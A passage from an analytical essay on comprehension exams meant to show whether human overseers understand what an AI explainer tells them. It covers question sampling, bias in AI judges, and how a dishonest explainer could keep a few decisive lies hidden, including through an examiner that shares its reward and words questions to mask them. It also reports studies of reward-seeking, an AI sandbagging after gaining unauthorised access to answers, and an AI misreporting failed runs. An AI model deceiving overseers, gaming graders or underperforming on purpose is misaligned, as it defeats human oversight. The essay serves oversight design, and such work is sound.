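A random question may have nothing to do with the decision. One commenter pointed out that if the questions systematically cover everything the AIs have beliefs about, most of the differences between P and P′ could be insignificant to a person. An overseer might understand the situation well overall but fail on details, or get the details right without noticing the change that mattered most. Armstrong admitted this was a real problem and said he was thinking about it.

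If only one pair in a million concerns the production database, then by the formula for memorising, an overseer who knows everything else and guesses about the database will still be right 99.99995% of the time. The explainer would lose almost nothing by leaving the database out. If the designers arranged for that pair to come up in one exam out of ten, the same omission would lower the overseer's accuracy by five percentage points. But the designers would have to know in advance that the database was important, and a question that comes up so often is also worth memorising.

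In June 2017, Armstrong returned to the problem in *Understanding the important facts*. He gives the example of an AI that is rewarded as much for teaching people about air pressure in Antarctica as for telling them whether free humans will still exist. He suggests looking for short statements that would make the overseer's beliefs more accurate. The overseer understands the important facts if no such statement would radically change their view of whether the outcome is good. By this standard, Grigorev did not understand the destroy command, because a single true sentence about the state file would have made him stop it.

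The standard has the advantage that nobody needs to list the important facts beforehand. But true statements can mislead if someone presents them in the worst possible light. In Armstrong's example, an AI mentions that everyone in a future world is under the influence of brain slugs, which sounds appalling until it adds that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat. He therefore allows for alarming statements if further true statements would undo their effect. This makes the standard harder to apply, because an examiner who finds an alarming fact must also look for other facts that would undo its effect, and it is not clear when to stop looking.

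A participant in the discussion of the exam proposed that a third AI, which would know P, write the questions. It would earn a reward when the examiner rates the question as close to 50-50, the explainer can answer it correctly from P′, and the overseer gets it wrong. The explainer would then have to prepare the overseer for the questions they were most likely to fail. The participant thought this was flawed because the questions should be hard but not impossible, and suggested also considering whether the AIs could predict the overseer's success.

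Even with that correction, the third AI would look for difficult questions, which are not always important. The exact size of a log file, for example, is hard to remember but doesn't help an overseer decide whether to run a command. The proposal might work better combined with Armstrong's later standard. The third AI could then earn its reward for questions that the overseer gets wrong and whose answers would change their decision.

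### Finding questions that need translating

Another reader had trouble imagining any subject that would suit the design. It requires a huge supply of formally defined questions that a machine can generate and that people can understand only after rewording. Rewording would not help with the examples this reader could think of. One question, about a physical system described by a huge table of numbers, asked whether the 2,356th quantity would exceed 21.783 after a certain time, and no wording would give a person an intuition for the answer.

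Software seems more promising. A program can list every resource in a cloud account and generate a question about what will happen to each one, and the designers could check the answers by running the command on a copy of the account. Balepur and colleagues' language model also wrote questions about students' own code. But an engineer can understand most such questions without help. Armstrong says the second AI is unnecessary when people can easily understand the questions, and one of his readers suspected that it is always either unnecessary or useless. Even if that reader is wrong, a translation seems hardest to find where people need it most.

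The design also requires both AIs to start from the same beliefs, which may be hard to arrange in practice. In simple cases, the examiner could be a copy of the explainer saved before it saw the new evidence. But if the explainer saw the evidence first and later learned something else that the examiner should also know, no earlier copy would have the right knowledge, and the designers would have to build a version of the AI that had never existed. Armstrong thought this problem less serious than the choice of questions, since the design at least describes what to aim for.

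The simple case is easy with present-day language models, because the designers can start two copies of one model and put the state file in the prompt of only one. The difficulty remains for anything both copies learned in training, because nobody can reliably remove a single fact from a trained model without changing the rest of its knowledge.

### Why one question can motivate an explainer

One yes/no question can give the explainer a good reason to teach well, even though it reveals very little about the person who answers it. The probability that an overseer answers a random question correctly equals the share of all the questions they could answer correctly. An explainer therefore maximises its expected reward by raising that share, whether the overseer faces one question or a hundred.

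This reasoning fits an AI that knows the rules and plans accordingly, but an AI that learns by trial and error needs many exams before it can tell good teaching from bad. Suppose overseers can answer 80% of the questions after one kind of explanation and 75% after another. By the usual statistical formula, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,100 exams for each kind. With one exam for every thousand explanations, that is more than a million explanations of each kind. A developer who wanted to train an explainer this way would probably have to hold exams much more often, or replace most of the human candidates with simulated ones.

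### What it takes to certify an overseer

An organisation that wants to know whether a particular overseer has understood needs more questions. Suppose the overseer must get 9 out of 10 yes/no questions right. Someone who guesses will pass about 1% of the time. Someone who can answer 90% of all the questions will pass only about 74% of the time, so the exam will fail roughly one in four of these competent overseers. Someone who can answer 75% of the questions will pass 24% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 8 would let 93% of the competent overseers through, but also more than 5% of those who guess.

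*Understanding Understanding* offers a more general approach. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a subject as a set of questions, each with a probability that reflects how common, important or difficult it is. Every possible answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". Depending on the question, "I don't know" may earn a good score or a poor one. A person or machine understands the subject if its average score over all the questions reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very low limit.

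The second condition suits the work of an overseer. Getting the size of a log file wrong is harmless, but no number of correct answers about log files makes up for saying that the course platform is safe when the command is about to delete it. The definition also provides a way to record which questions matter most, although somebody still has to decide on the probabilities and scores.

Nobody can ask every question, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate what a random sample of questions can show. By their figures, a short exam can show less at 95% confidence than one might hope.

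| Random questions asked | True average score is at least this, if the person scores 90% | True rate of ridiculous answers is at most this, if the person gives none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 26% |
| 100 | 81% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 0.03% |

An overseer who scores 9 out of 10 has not yet shown that they meet even a 70% standard. An overseer who gives no ridiculous answers to ten questions could still give them to a quarter of all questions. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to rule out frequent ridiculous answers. They acknowledge that no school test could be that long, and an overseer with a command waiting for approval has even less time than a pupil taking a test.

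Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations to reduce the number of questions. If a person states the procedure they used to find an answer, and it also covers many other questions, the examiner can give them credit for all of those at once. For example, Grigorev might have said that he looks for each resource in the state file, because Terraform deletes whatever the file lists. That would cover every question about whether a given resource will survive. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example, half of the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the subject explains exactly how it multiplies. The examiner can then ask only about literature. Each question is then worth as much as four were before for estimating the average score, and as much as about two were for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers.

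The saving depends on two conditions: the person used the procedure they described, and they would apply it correctly every time. The second condition is doubtful for a tired engineer late at night. An overseer can also apply the right procedure to the wrong state file, as Grigorev might have done.

Schools need far fewer than 1,000 questions, which *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand things. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the error with one well-chosen question. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept, because none of the usual human misunderstandings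 would produce those answers.

They tested whether seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example of it. A person who could define the concept so well would rarely do that badly. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that an exam designed around human errors can pass a learner whose errors are different.

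A few well-chosen questions are probably enough to test a human overseer who learned about a plan in the ordinary way, by reading a document or talking to a colleague. That is less certain if an AI rewarded for exam results taught them. Such an AI could leave people with gaps and shortcuts that no human teacher would produce and that no examiner has learned to look for. The memory palace is an extreme case, but an overseer who had learned only the rule about creation dates would be just as hard to catch with standard questions. Before trusting a short exam, an organisation would have to give a much longer one to some of the people its explainer had taught, find out what they typically got wrong, and choose the short exam's questions accordingly.

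## Is a second AI needed if the first can be trusted?

When Armstrong published the first version of his exam, a reader on the forum LessWrong could not see when anyone would need it. If the overseer does not trust the explainer, the reader argued, nothing guarantees that the explanation or the questions reflect reality. The explainer could choose something easy to explain, and the overseer would then answer every question correctly. If the overseer trusts the explainer, the second AI is unnecessary, because the explainer can question the overseer directly.

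The claim about trusted explainers is easier to accept, and student-teacher questioning has advantages. A trusted explainer does not need the rules that keep Armstrong's examiner ignorant of the answers and limit its contact with the overseer. It can ask as many questions as the overseer has time for, follow up on vague replies, and correct mistakes immediately. Doctors do something similar when they ask patients to repeat a treatment plan in their own words.

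### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong answered that the exam is an attempt to define trustworthiness. He proposed that an AI's answer is truthful, or at least informative, if the listener can afterwards answer questions about the subject reasonably well. The reader had assumed that the overseer already trusts the explainer, whereas Armstrong wanted a standard for deciding which explainers deserve trust.

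In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong asks whether an AI should allow for people's biases by telling them something inaccurate that leaves them with a more accurate picture. His exam would reward an AI for doing this. Suppose a command has a 70% chance of deleting a database, and the engineer in charge habitually discounts warnings. If the AI tells her the deletion is certain, she may come to believe the chance is 70%. If it gives her the true figure, she may believe the chance is only 40%. An AI that exaggerates would do better on the exam, but most overseers would probably not call it trustworthy.

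Even if an exam is the right standard, a second AI may not be needed to run it. Armstrong's reason for using one was translation, since he expected that people usually could not understand the questions as they stood. If they could, he added, they might just have the first AI answer many of them. This goes further than the reader did, because it would also make student-teacher questioning unnecessary. Grigorev could have asked Claude whether the command would affect the course platform, and a careful answer would have helped him more than a quiz, but he would have had to think of the question.

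Translation does not strictly require a separate system either. One commenter on the essay suggested imagining the exam with a single AI that rewords every question first, then receives the new evidence and talks to the overseer. Rewording a million questions to ask one would be wasteful, but a copy of the model that has not seen the evidence could reword only the question that comes up.

A translator also has to write clearly, which is harder to assume. According to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the file the command deleted". The models differ noticeably, so designers might choose a translator for its prose.

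### When a single AI asks the questions

Some experimental evidence supports letting one AI both explain and check understanding. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They compared people who got no feedback, people who read an AI's explanations, and people who read questions the AI had made from the relevant information. The questions made people significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either alternative. The comparison was demanding because the AI's explanations were always correct, so people could have done well simply by believing them. According to MIT Media Lab's project page, which lists 210 participants, the questions also made people keener to check other sources.

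The experiment resembles the situation the LessWrong reader had in mind, in which an AI has the right information and only needs to get people to think. But the questions were prompts for reasoning, and the study measured people's verdicts on the statements. *Questions* (2025) similarly offers a taxonomy of Socratic questions for a "reflection machine" that would question people as they make decisions. An overseer may think hard about such a question and still reach the wrong answer, which the AI can detect only if it also marks the reply.

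A later experiment gives weaker support. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) showed 108 people 20 pairs of meals and asked which meal in each pair would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. Participants chose once on their own, again after seeing an AI's recommendation, and a third time with one of six kinds of help, such as a written explanation or the AI's level of confidence. For a group of 18 participants, the AI asked questions about how the meals would affect blood sugar. The questions did not significantly improve the accuracy of their choices (p = 0.302).

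It is unclear whether the questions helped people decide when to follow the AI, because Chen and colleagues contradict themselves. They report in one passage that people became significantly better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and in another that the questions made them worse at this. Neither passage gives figures. Their text also says that trust fell significantly after the questions (p = 0.032), but their table gives that value for a different group, which saw a chart of past performance. For the group that got questions, the table shows a smaller fall that is not significant (p = 0.100). The experiment had only 18 people per group and was designed to detect large effects, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

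### Honest explainers can be wrong

The meal experiment is more informative about what happens when an AI with no reason to mislead anyone makes mistakes. The AI recommended the wrong meal in 486 of 2,160 choices (22.5%). Chen and colleagues' counts show how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation when it differed from their first choice, before they got any further help.

| AI's recommendation | Participant's first choice | Number of disagreements | Participant switched to the AI's choice |
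|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 481 | 200 (42%) |
| Wrong | Right | 203 | 94 (46%) |

Participants followed the AI about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Even if they completely trusted its intentions, following its advice could leave them worse off.

Trusting an explainer can therefore mean trusting that it is honest, so that it tries to give the overseer a true picture, or that it is reliable, so that its own picture is true. The argument that a trusted explainer can do its own testing assumes both. A doctor who asks a patient to repeat a treatment plan finds out whether the patient misheard the dose, but not whether the doctor prescribed the wrong one.

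An explainer's mistakes can also end up in its questions. One participant in the meal experiment complained that the AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was none. Another said that the mistake made them want to pick the other meal. The questions happened to be useful because they revealed the AI's mistake to people who could see the plate. Similarly, if Claude had asked Grigorev what would remain in the old state file after the command ran, he might have wondered why it was using the old file at all. But this only works if the explainer's questions happen to reveal its mistaken assumption and the overseer can tell that it's wrong.

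An AI that tests people on its own explanation is less likely to ask about something it has overlooked. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had quizzed the person responsible for the project, that person could have received full marks for recalling that 22% of runs failed and explaining that the models found the task hard. A question about the output limit would have exposed the flaw, but an AI that had not recognised the flaw would have had little reason to ask.

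Such mistakes are still a concern with newer models. In Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch's work met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Armstrong's second AI would not catch this kind of honest mistake. It knows less than the explainer and only rewords the questions, and his rules allow an answer to count as correct if it matches the explainer's estimate. To catch the mistake, a second AI would have to look at the experiment's settings and write its own questions and answer key. That would break Armstrong's rule that the examiner must not know the answers, but he has that rule because his examiner earns a reward when the overseer passes. An examiner with no stake in the result can know the answers, as human examiners usually do.

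### An explainer that marks its own teaching

In student-teacher questioning, the explainer also decides whether the overseer's replies are good enough. This is easy with yes/no questions, but when overseers answer in their own words, the explainer has to judge whether "it clears out the leftovers" shows an understanding of which resources a command will delete. It might too readily accept replies that repeat its own wording and reasoning. The closest evidence comes from models judging their own answers.

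In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer, so that a model would not look biased just because it wrote better answers.

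On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight showed this bias, which ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias. On average, it ranked its own answers between first and second, while the other models ranked them between fourth and fifth. The other models are an imperfect standard because they may share mistakes, and the researchers had not finished a comparison with doctors' judgments.

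The bias appeared even with the authors' names hidden, so hiding them does not solve the problem. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the list of marking criteria also made little difference. The models were probably responding to style or to shared ideas about what makes a good answer. If so, an overseer who has just learned a subject from a model may benefit from some of the same bias by sounding like that model.

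The bias was less consistent when the models gave scores. Four of the eight scored their own answers clearly higher than the other models did, two scored them about the same, and two scored them lower. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. A comprehension check usually needs a pass mark rather than a ranking, so the average bias of 1.22 places does not translate directly into undeserved passes. Designers would have to measure how lenient their chosen model is.

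Some apparent favouritism may be incompetence. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also fail to recognise that the answer is wrong, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by comparing models' preference for their own answers with a baseline from other models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, correcting for this baseline removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, self-preference lost statistical significance in only four of 11 models after the correction, so many models still seem to have a real preference for their own answers.

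The two causes need different remedies. If the explainer favours its own work, a different model of equal ability could mark the overseer more fairly. If the explainer cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, an equally able replacement may do no better, and the examiner needs more ability or better information. A more capable explainer is not necessarily a fairer judge of its own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

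### How different the second AI has to be

A second AI can correct the explainer's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. Another model from the same company may not be different enough. In Ansari and colleagues' study, models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models from other families did. That average includes models' rankings of their own answers, and the researchers caution that they cannot properly separate a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for its family's. But a rough calculation from their two averages suggests that other models in the family still rank an answer about 1.2 places higher than models outside it do, compared with 1.4 for the model that wrote the answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies models that work with images as well as text, also reports a preference for related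 models in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

These studies measure shared tastes, and two models could like the same style without making the same factual errors. To calculate the effect of shared errors, suppose an explainer and a second AI each choose the wrong meal 22.5% of the time, as the AI did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If the second AI repeats a share *c* of the explainer's errors, both will be wrong in 0.225 × *c* of all cases. With only two meals to choose from, they will disagree in 2 × 0.225 × (1 − *c*) of cases.

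| Share of the explainer's errors that the second AI repeats | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (unrelated errors) | 5% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% | 11% | 22.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| 100% | 22.5% | 0% | 22.5% |

The more errors the two AIs share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. An overseer may be reassured to see them agree 91% of the time, even though a fifth of the agreed answers are wrong. When they disagree, the overseer learns that the case needs a closer look but not which AI to believe, because the two are equally accurate in this example and each is the wrong one in half of their disagreements.

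How much a copy of the explainer can help depends on where the mistake came from. If the explainer never looked at a decisive fact, a fresh copy that does look may catch the mistake. A second copy of Claude, told only to open the state file and list what the command would delete, would probably have found Grigorev's production database. If the mistake comes from a habit the model learned in training, such as treating failed runs as evidence of weak models, a copy will probably repeat it even if it reads all the files. A model from another company is a better choice in that case, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

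For simple facts, an ordinary program can be more independent of the explainer than any model. A short script that lists the contents of a state file does not share a language model's tendencies or depend on what the explainer believes. If the answer key comes from the script, even the explainer could safely ask the overseer what the command will delete.

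## What does a passed exam show if the first AI cannot be trusted?

Armstrong's rules allow the exam to be graded against either the truth or the explainer's own estimate of it. These two answer keys would rarely differ for an honest and well-informed explainer, but if the explainer is dishonest, whether a pass shows anything depends largely on which key is used.

The reader who objected to Armstrong's exam worried that an untrusted explainer would teach something easy and let the overseer get full marks. Fixed questions prevent this because neither AI chooses what the exam covers. An explainer that talked only about what "terraform destroy" does in general would leave Grigorev guessing at questions about the course platform. But an explainer can still teach falsehoods about the subject the exam covers.

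Suppose a dishonest explainer in Claude's place had told Grigorev that Terraform was reading the new state file. If his exam answers were scored against the explainer's stated estimate, he would pass by saying that the course platform was safe, and he would score higher the better he had learned the false explanation.

What a passed exam shows depends largely on how designers obtain the explainer's estimate. *True understanding comes from passing exams* assumes they can get an AI to report a formal property of its model, such as the probability it assigns to an event. If they could read that probability directly, a lying explainer would lose marks, because Grigorev's answer would contradict what the explainer believed. But if the explainer states the estimate itself, it can give one that matches its false explanation. Steyvers and colleagues extracted internal probabilities from language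 models that had no particular reason to hide anything, and even those probabilities were informative but far from perfect.

Scoring answers against the truth avoids this problem, but then someone has to find out the truth. This is easier if exams are rare. If the examiner asks one question after every thousandth explanation, an organisation can put a lot of work into finding each correct answer, for example by running the command on a copy of the account or hiring an outside expert. Some questions can't practically be answered this way, such as whether a company will still be glad of a plan in twenty years. The explainer may have the only answer key for these questions, which are also the ones where overseers depend on it most.

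### Three false claims in a hundred

A dishonest explainer can do well even with a true answer key if it lies rarely. Suppose it teaches an engineer 100 claims about a planned deletion, and 97 of them are true. The three false claims are that the production database is not on the list, that the backups are safe, and that she can undo the deletion. She would stop the command if she knew the truth about any of them. She learns all 100 claims, and the exam has one question about each.

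She scores 100% on the full exam by the explainer's answer key and 97% by the correct answers. Most examiners would consider even 97% excellent. A short exam is even less likely to reveal the problem. If the examiner draws ten questions at random, allowing repeats, the chance that at least one tests a false claim is only 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%.

| Random questions asked | Chance of touching a false claim, with repeats | Chance without repeats |
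|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 27% |
| 30 | 60% | 66% |
| 50 | 78% | 88% |
| 63 | 85% | 95% |
| 99 | 95% | 100% |

Even if an exam asks about a false claim, someone who believes the claim can still pass if the examiner looks only at the total score. The engineer would usually get just one of the ten questions wrong, and with a pass mark of nine she would fail only about 3.5% of the time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's separate limit on "ridiculous" answers would fail her for a single wrong answer about the database, but only if someone had marked that question as decisive beforehand.

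The explainer also has to avoid lies that would make the engineer get many answers wrong. If it lied about which state file Terraform was reading, the engineer might be wrong about half of what the command would delete, and ten random questions would expose the lie 99.9% of the time. An exam graded against the truth is therefore good at catching lies that spoil many answers, but bad at catching a lie that spoils only two or three, and those few answers can matter just as much to the person who approves the command.

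### When deceiving pays

Armstrong's rare, unannounced exams give an explainer a reason to teach well if its only goal is its exam reward. Such an explainer gains nothing from lying, so even a small chance of losing marks is enough to deter it. An explainer with another goal, such as getting a particular plan approved, may gain enough from lying to accept that risk.

Suppose a successful lie is worth G to the explainer and being caught costs it C. One explanation in 1,000 leads to an exam, and the exam exposes the lie with probability d. If the explainer keeps its gain either way, lying pays on average whenever

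G > (1/1,000) × d × C.

Even if every exam exposed every lie, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain from lying. With the engineer's three false claims, it would have to be even larger.

| Exam, held after one explanation in 1,000 | Chance that it exposes the lie | Cost needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect investigation | 100% | 1,000 times the gain |
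| Ten random questions, scored by the truth | 26% | About 3,800 times the gain |
| One random question, scored by the truth | 3% | About 33,000 times the gain |
| Any questions, scored by the explainer's key | 0% | No cost is enough |

These figures rest on the generous assumption that any wrong answer leads someone to investigate and find the lie. It is also unclear what penalty could be thousands of times larger than what an AI gains by lying. Developers can lower its reward, retrain it or withdraw it, but a model they already plan to replace in a few months may have little to lose. And if a lie led to something irreversible, the overseers might no longer be able to penalize the AI at all.

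Rare exams are more likely to catch repeated lying than a single lie. An explainer that lied 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of facing at least one exam, and a perfect investigation would then catch it. With Armstrong's single random question, the chance that any question touched on a false claim over the same 1,000 lies would be only about 3%.

Organisations could improve on this by examining overseers more often when the stakes are high. If an organisation held a ten-question exam before every irreversible command, the penalty needed to deter the engineer's explainer would fall from 3,800 times the gain to about four times. A failed exam would also stop the command, so the explainer would lose that gain. The extra exams would take up more of the overseer's time.

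### Two AIs with the same reward

Armstrong's examiner does not know the answers, but it shares the explainer's reward and could still help to keep a lie hidden.

Suppose the explainer has told the engineer that the command will only clear away leftovers. The random draw then picks a technical question about whether the number of production databases will fall to zero. The true answer is yes. If the examiner translated the question plainly as "Will you lose the production database?", the engineer would say no, and neither AI would earn its reward. But if the examiner words it as "Will the clean-up remove everything on its list?", she will say yes. Her answer matches the true one, so both AIs earn their reward even though she still believes the lie.

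Two copies of one model might do this without communicating, because both might tend to call a deletion a clean-up. Training that rewarded them jointly could strengthen that tendency. Armstrong's paired questions would not reveal the problem either, because the examiner could phrase the opposite question as "Will anything on the list be left?" The engineer would think she had understood the plan, unlike someone who has memorised a code such as the memory palace.

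Someone therefore has to check that each question still means the same thing after translation. An unrelated model could do this, or a person could check a sample, although people may find the original questions hard to follow.

Another option is to reward one of the AIs for finding the overseer's mistakes, as a participant suggested doing with a third AI in the discussion of *True understanding comes from passing exams*. With an independent answer key, the third AI would have good reason to look for the engineer's three false beliefs. But it would be rewarded only for questions that the explainer could answer correctly, so the explainer could protect its lies by pretending not to know the answers to the questions about those beliefs. If the key came from the explainer, the engineer's answers would match it, and the third AI would find no mistakes. Debate goes further by having the second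 AI argue against the explainer with whatever evidence it can find.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Training might teach an explainer to aim for whatever its grader rewards, even if it started out with no hidden plan. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and the developer's leadership another, while the second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the researchers counted this as reward-seeking.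 They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often. In another test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a task.

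| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would earn a reward, and less honest when it believed something else would. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have thought training had improved it.

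These figures do not describe a released product, and o3 is now an old model. Højmark and colleagues also caution that their results hold only for the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly coding. Nobody in the experiment had to understand an explanation. But a comprehension check is also a grader, so training an explainer on exam results would create the same kind of pressure.

A reward-seeker is close to the AI that Armstrong had in mind. It would teach the truth if the answer key were correct and it could never tell when an exam was coming. But if the key comes from a fallible human or from the explainer itself, the AI has a reason to teach whatever matches the key.

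Some models seem to recognise tests. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 in its prompt that users and the grader wanted different things, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. They also describe a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A dishonest explainer could similarly leave a few harmless gaps in an overseer's knowledge so that a score of 94% looked natural.

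### What misleading explanations do to their readers

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports an early experiment on how much harm an explainer can do if it tries. A larger language model taught a smaller one to answer yes/no questions that required several facts. The smaller model answered using either its own explanation or one from the larger model.

The student got 58% of the questions right with its own explanations and up to 63% with a helpful teacher's. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained only the 40% of questions on which it predicted its help would be most useful. Once the teacher had explained 60% of the questions, further explanations lowered accuracy because the teacher made mistakes too. In a test with other models, some of the benefit also carried over to questions that the teacher had not explained.

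The researchers then made the teacher harmful in two ways. In the first, it reversed its ranking and began with the questions where it expected its explanations to help least or do the most damage. By the time it had explained 60% of the questions, the student was doing no better than chance. In the second, the teacher imitated deliberately false explanations, and the student scored only about two points lower than it did with honest ones.

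Choosing what to explain therefore did much more damage than inventing falsehoods. The reversed ranking changed only which explanations the student received, so someone searching them for deliberate lies would presumably have found only the teacher's ordinary mistakes. An exam on the material the teacher chose to cover would miss this kind of harm. Armstrong's fixed list of questions would be more likely to catch it, because the list also covers what the teacher left out.

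The models were small even by 2023 standards, and the student could not disregard an explanation once the teacher had given it. People can be more sceptical, but a recent study suggests that scepticism often does not protect them from being misled when they cannot check an answer themselves.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam were correct. The participants could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. They were divided into five groups of 25. One group saw one-sided explanations from a language model that had been instructed to explain why the answer was correct,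 whether or not it was.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

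People who read a one-sided explanation accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% for people who read arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations create false trust, but their figures only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table), and people who saw no explanation did worst by that measure. One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

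The differences are also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and by a simple calculation, a gap as large as the one between 58% and 47% would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The safest conclusion is that people in every group judged poorly, since even the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study also asked people whether what they had read helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is close to asking whether they felt they understood it. Among people who saw the model's full reasoning, those who said it had helped accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. Those who said it had not helped accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. The pattern did not hold for one-sided explanations, so feeling that you understand is not always a bad sign. But someone who had carefully followed a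 wrong derivation could repeat every step, and would pass an exam that asked for those steps.

### What makes a question count as evidence

Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of how a weak questioner can check the claims of a powerful and possibly dishonest answerer. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a claim is true. The central requirement is soundness, which means that whatever the prover says, the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim is no greater than a small, known probability.

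Zhang and colleagues adapt this to a person, the overseer, who questions a language model. The claim must stay fixed throughout. In each round, the overseer picks a check, the model supplies the details, and the overseer sees whether they hold up. The overseer rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out.

Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim would pass a properly performed check, whatever the AI replied. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person performs the check properly. If a badly performed check always lets a false claim through, which is the worst case, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

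1 − c(1 − q).

The overseer multiplies these chances together as the checks succeed, and accepts the claim once the product falls to a limit set in advance, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove, without assuming the AI is honest, that the overseer will then accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the AI adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far.

A comprehension check scored by the explainer's key does badly by this standard. An overseer who has learned a false story will pass every question, so q equals 1 and the whole expression equals 1 too. Multiplying the risk by 1 doesn't reduce it, however many times the check is repeated. The model calls such questions clarification. An overseer can ask the AI to explain something to decide what to check next, but the reply does not count as evidence.

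When answers are scored against the truth, each question has a chance of exposing a false claim. If three of the explainer's 100 claims are false, an engineer who has learned all 100 answers a random question correctly with probability q = 0.97. It then takes 99 random questions to bring the risk that the engineer answers every one correctly below 5%. But this calculation assumes that the number of false claims is known. To be protected whatever the explainer does, the examiner has to assume that only one claim is false, which raises the number of questions needed to 299.

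### The conference schedule

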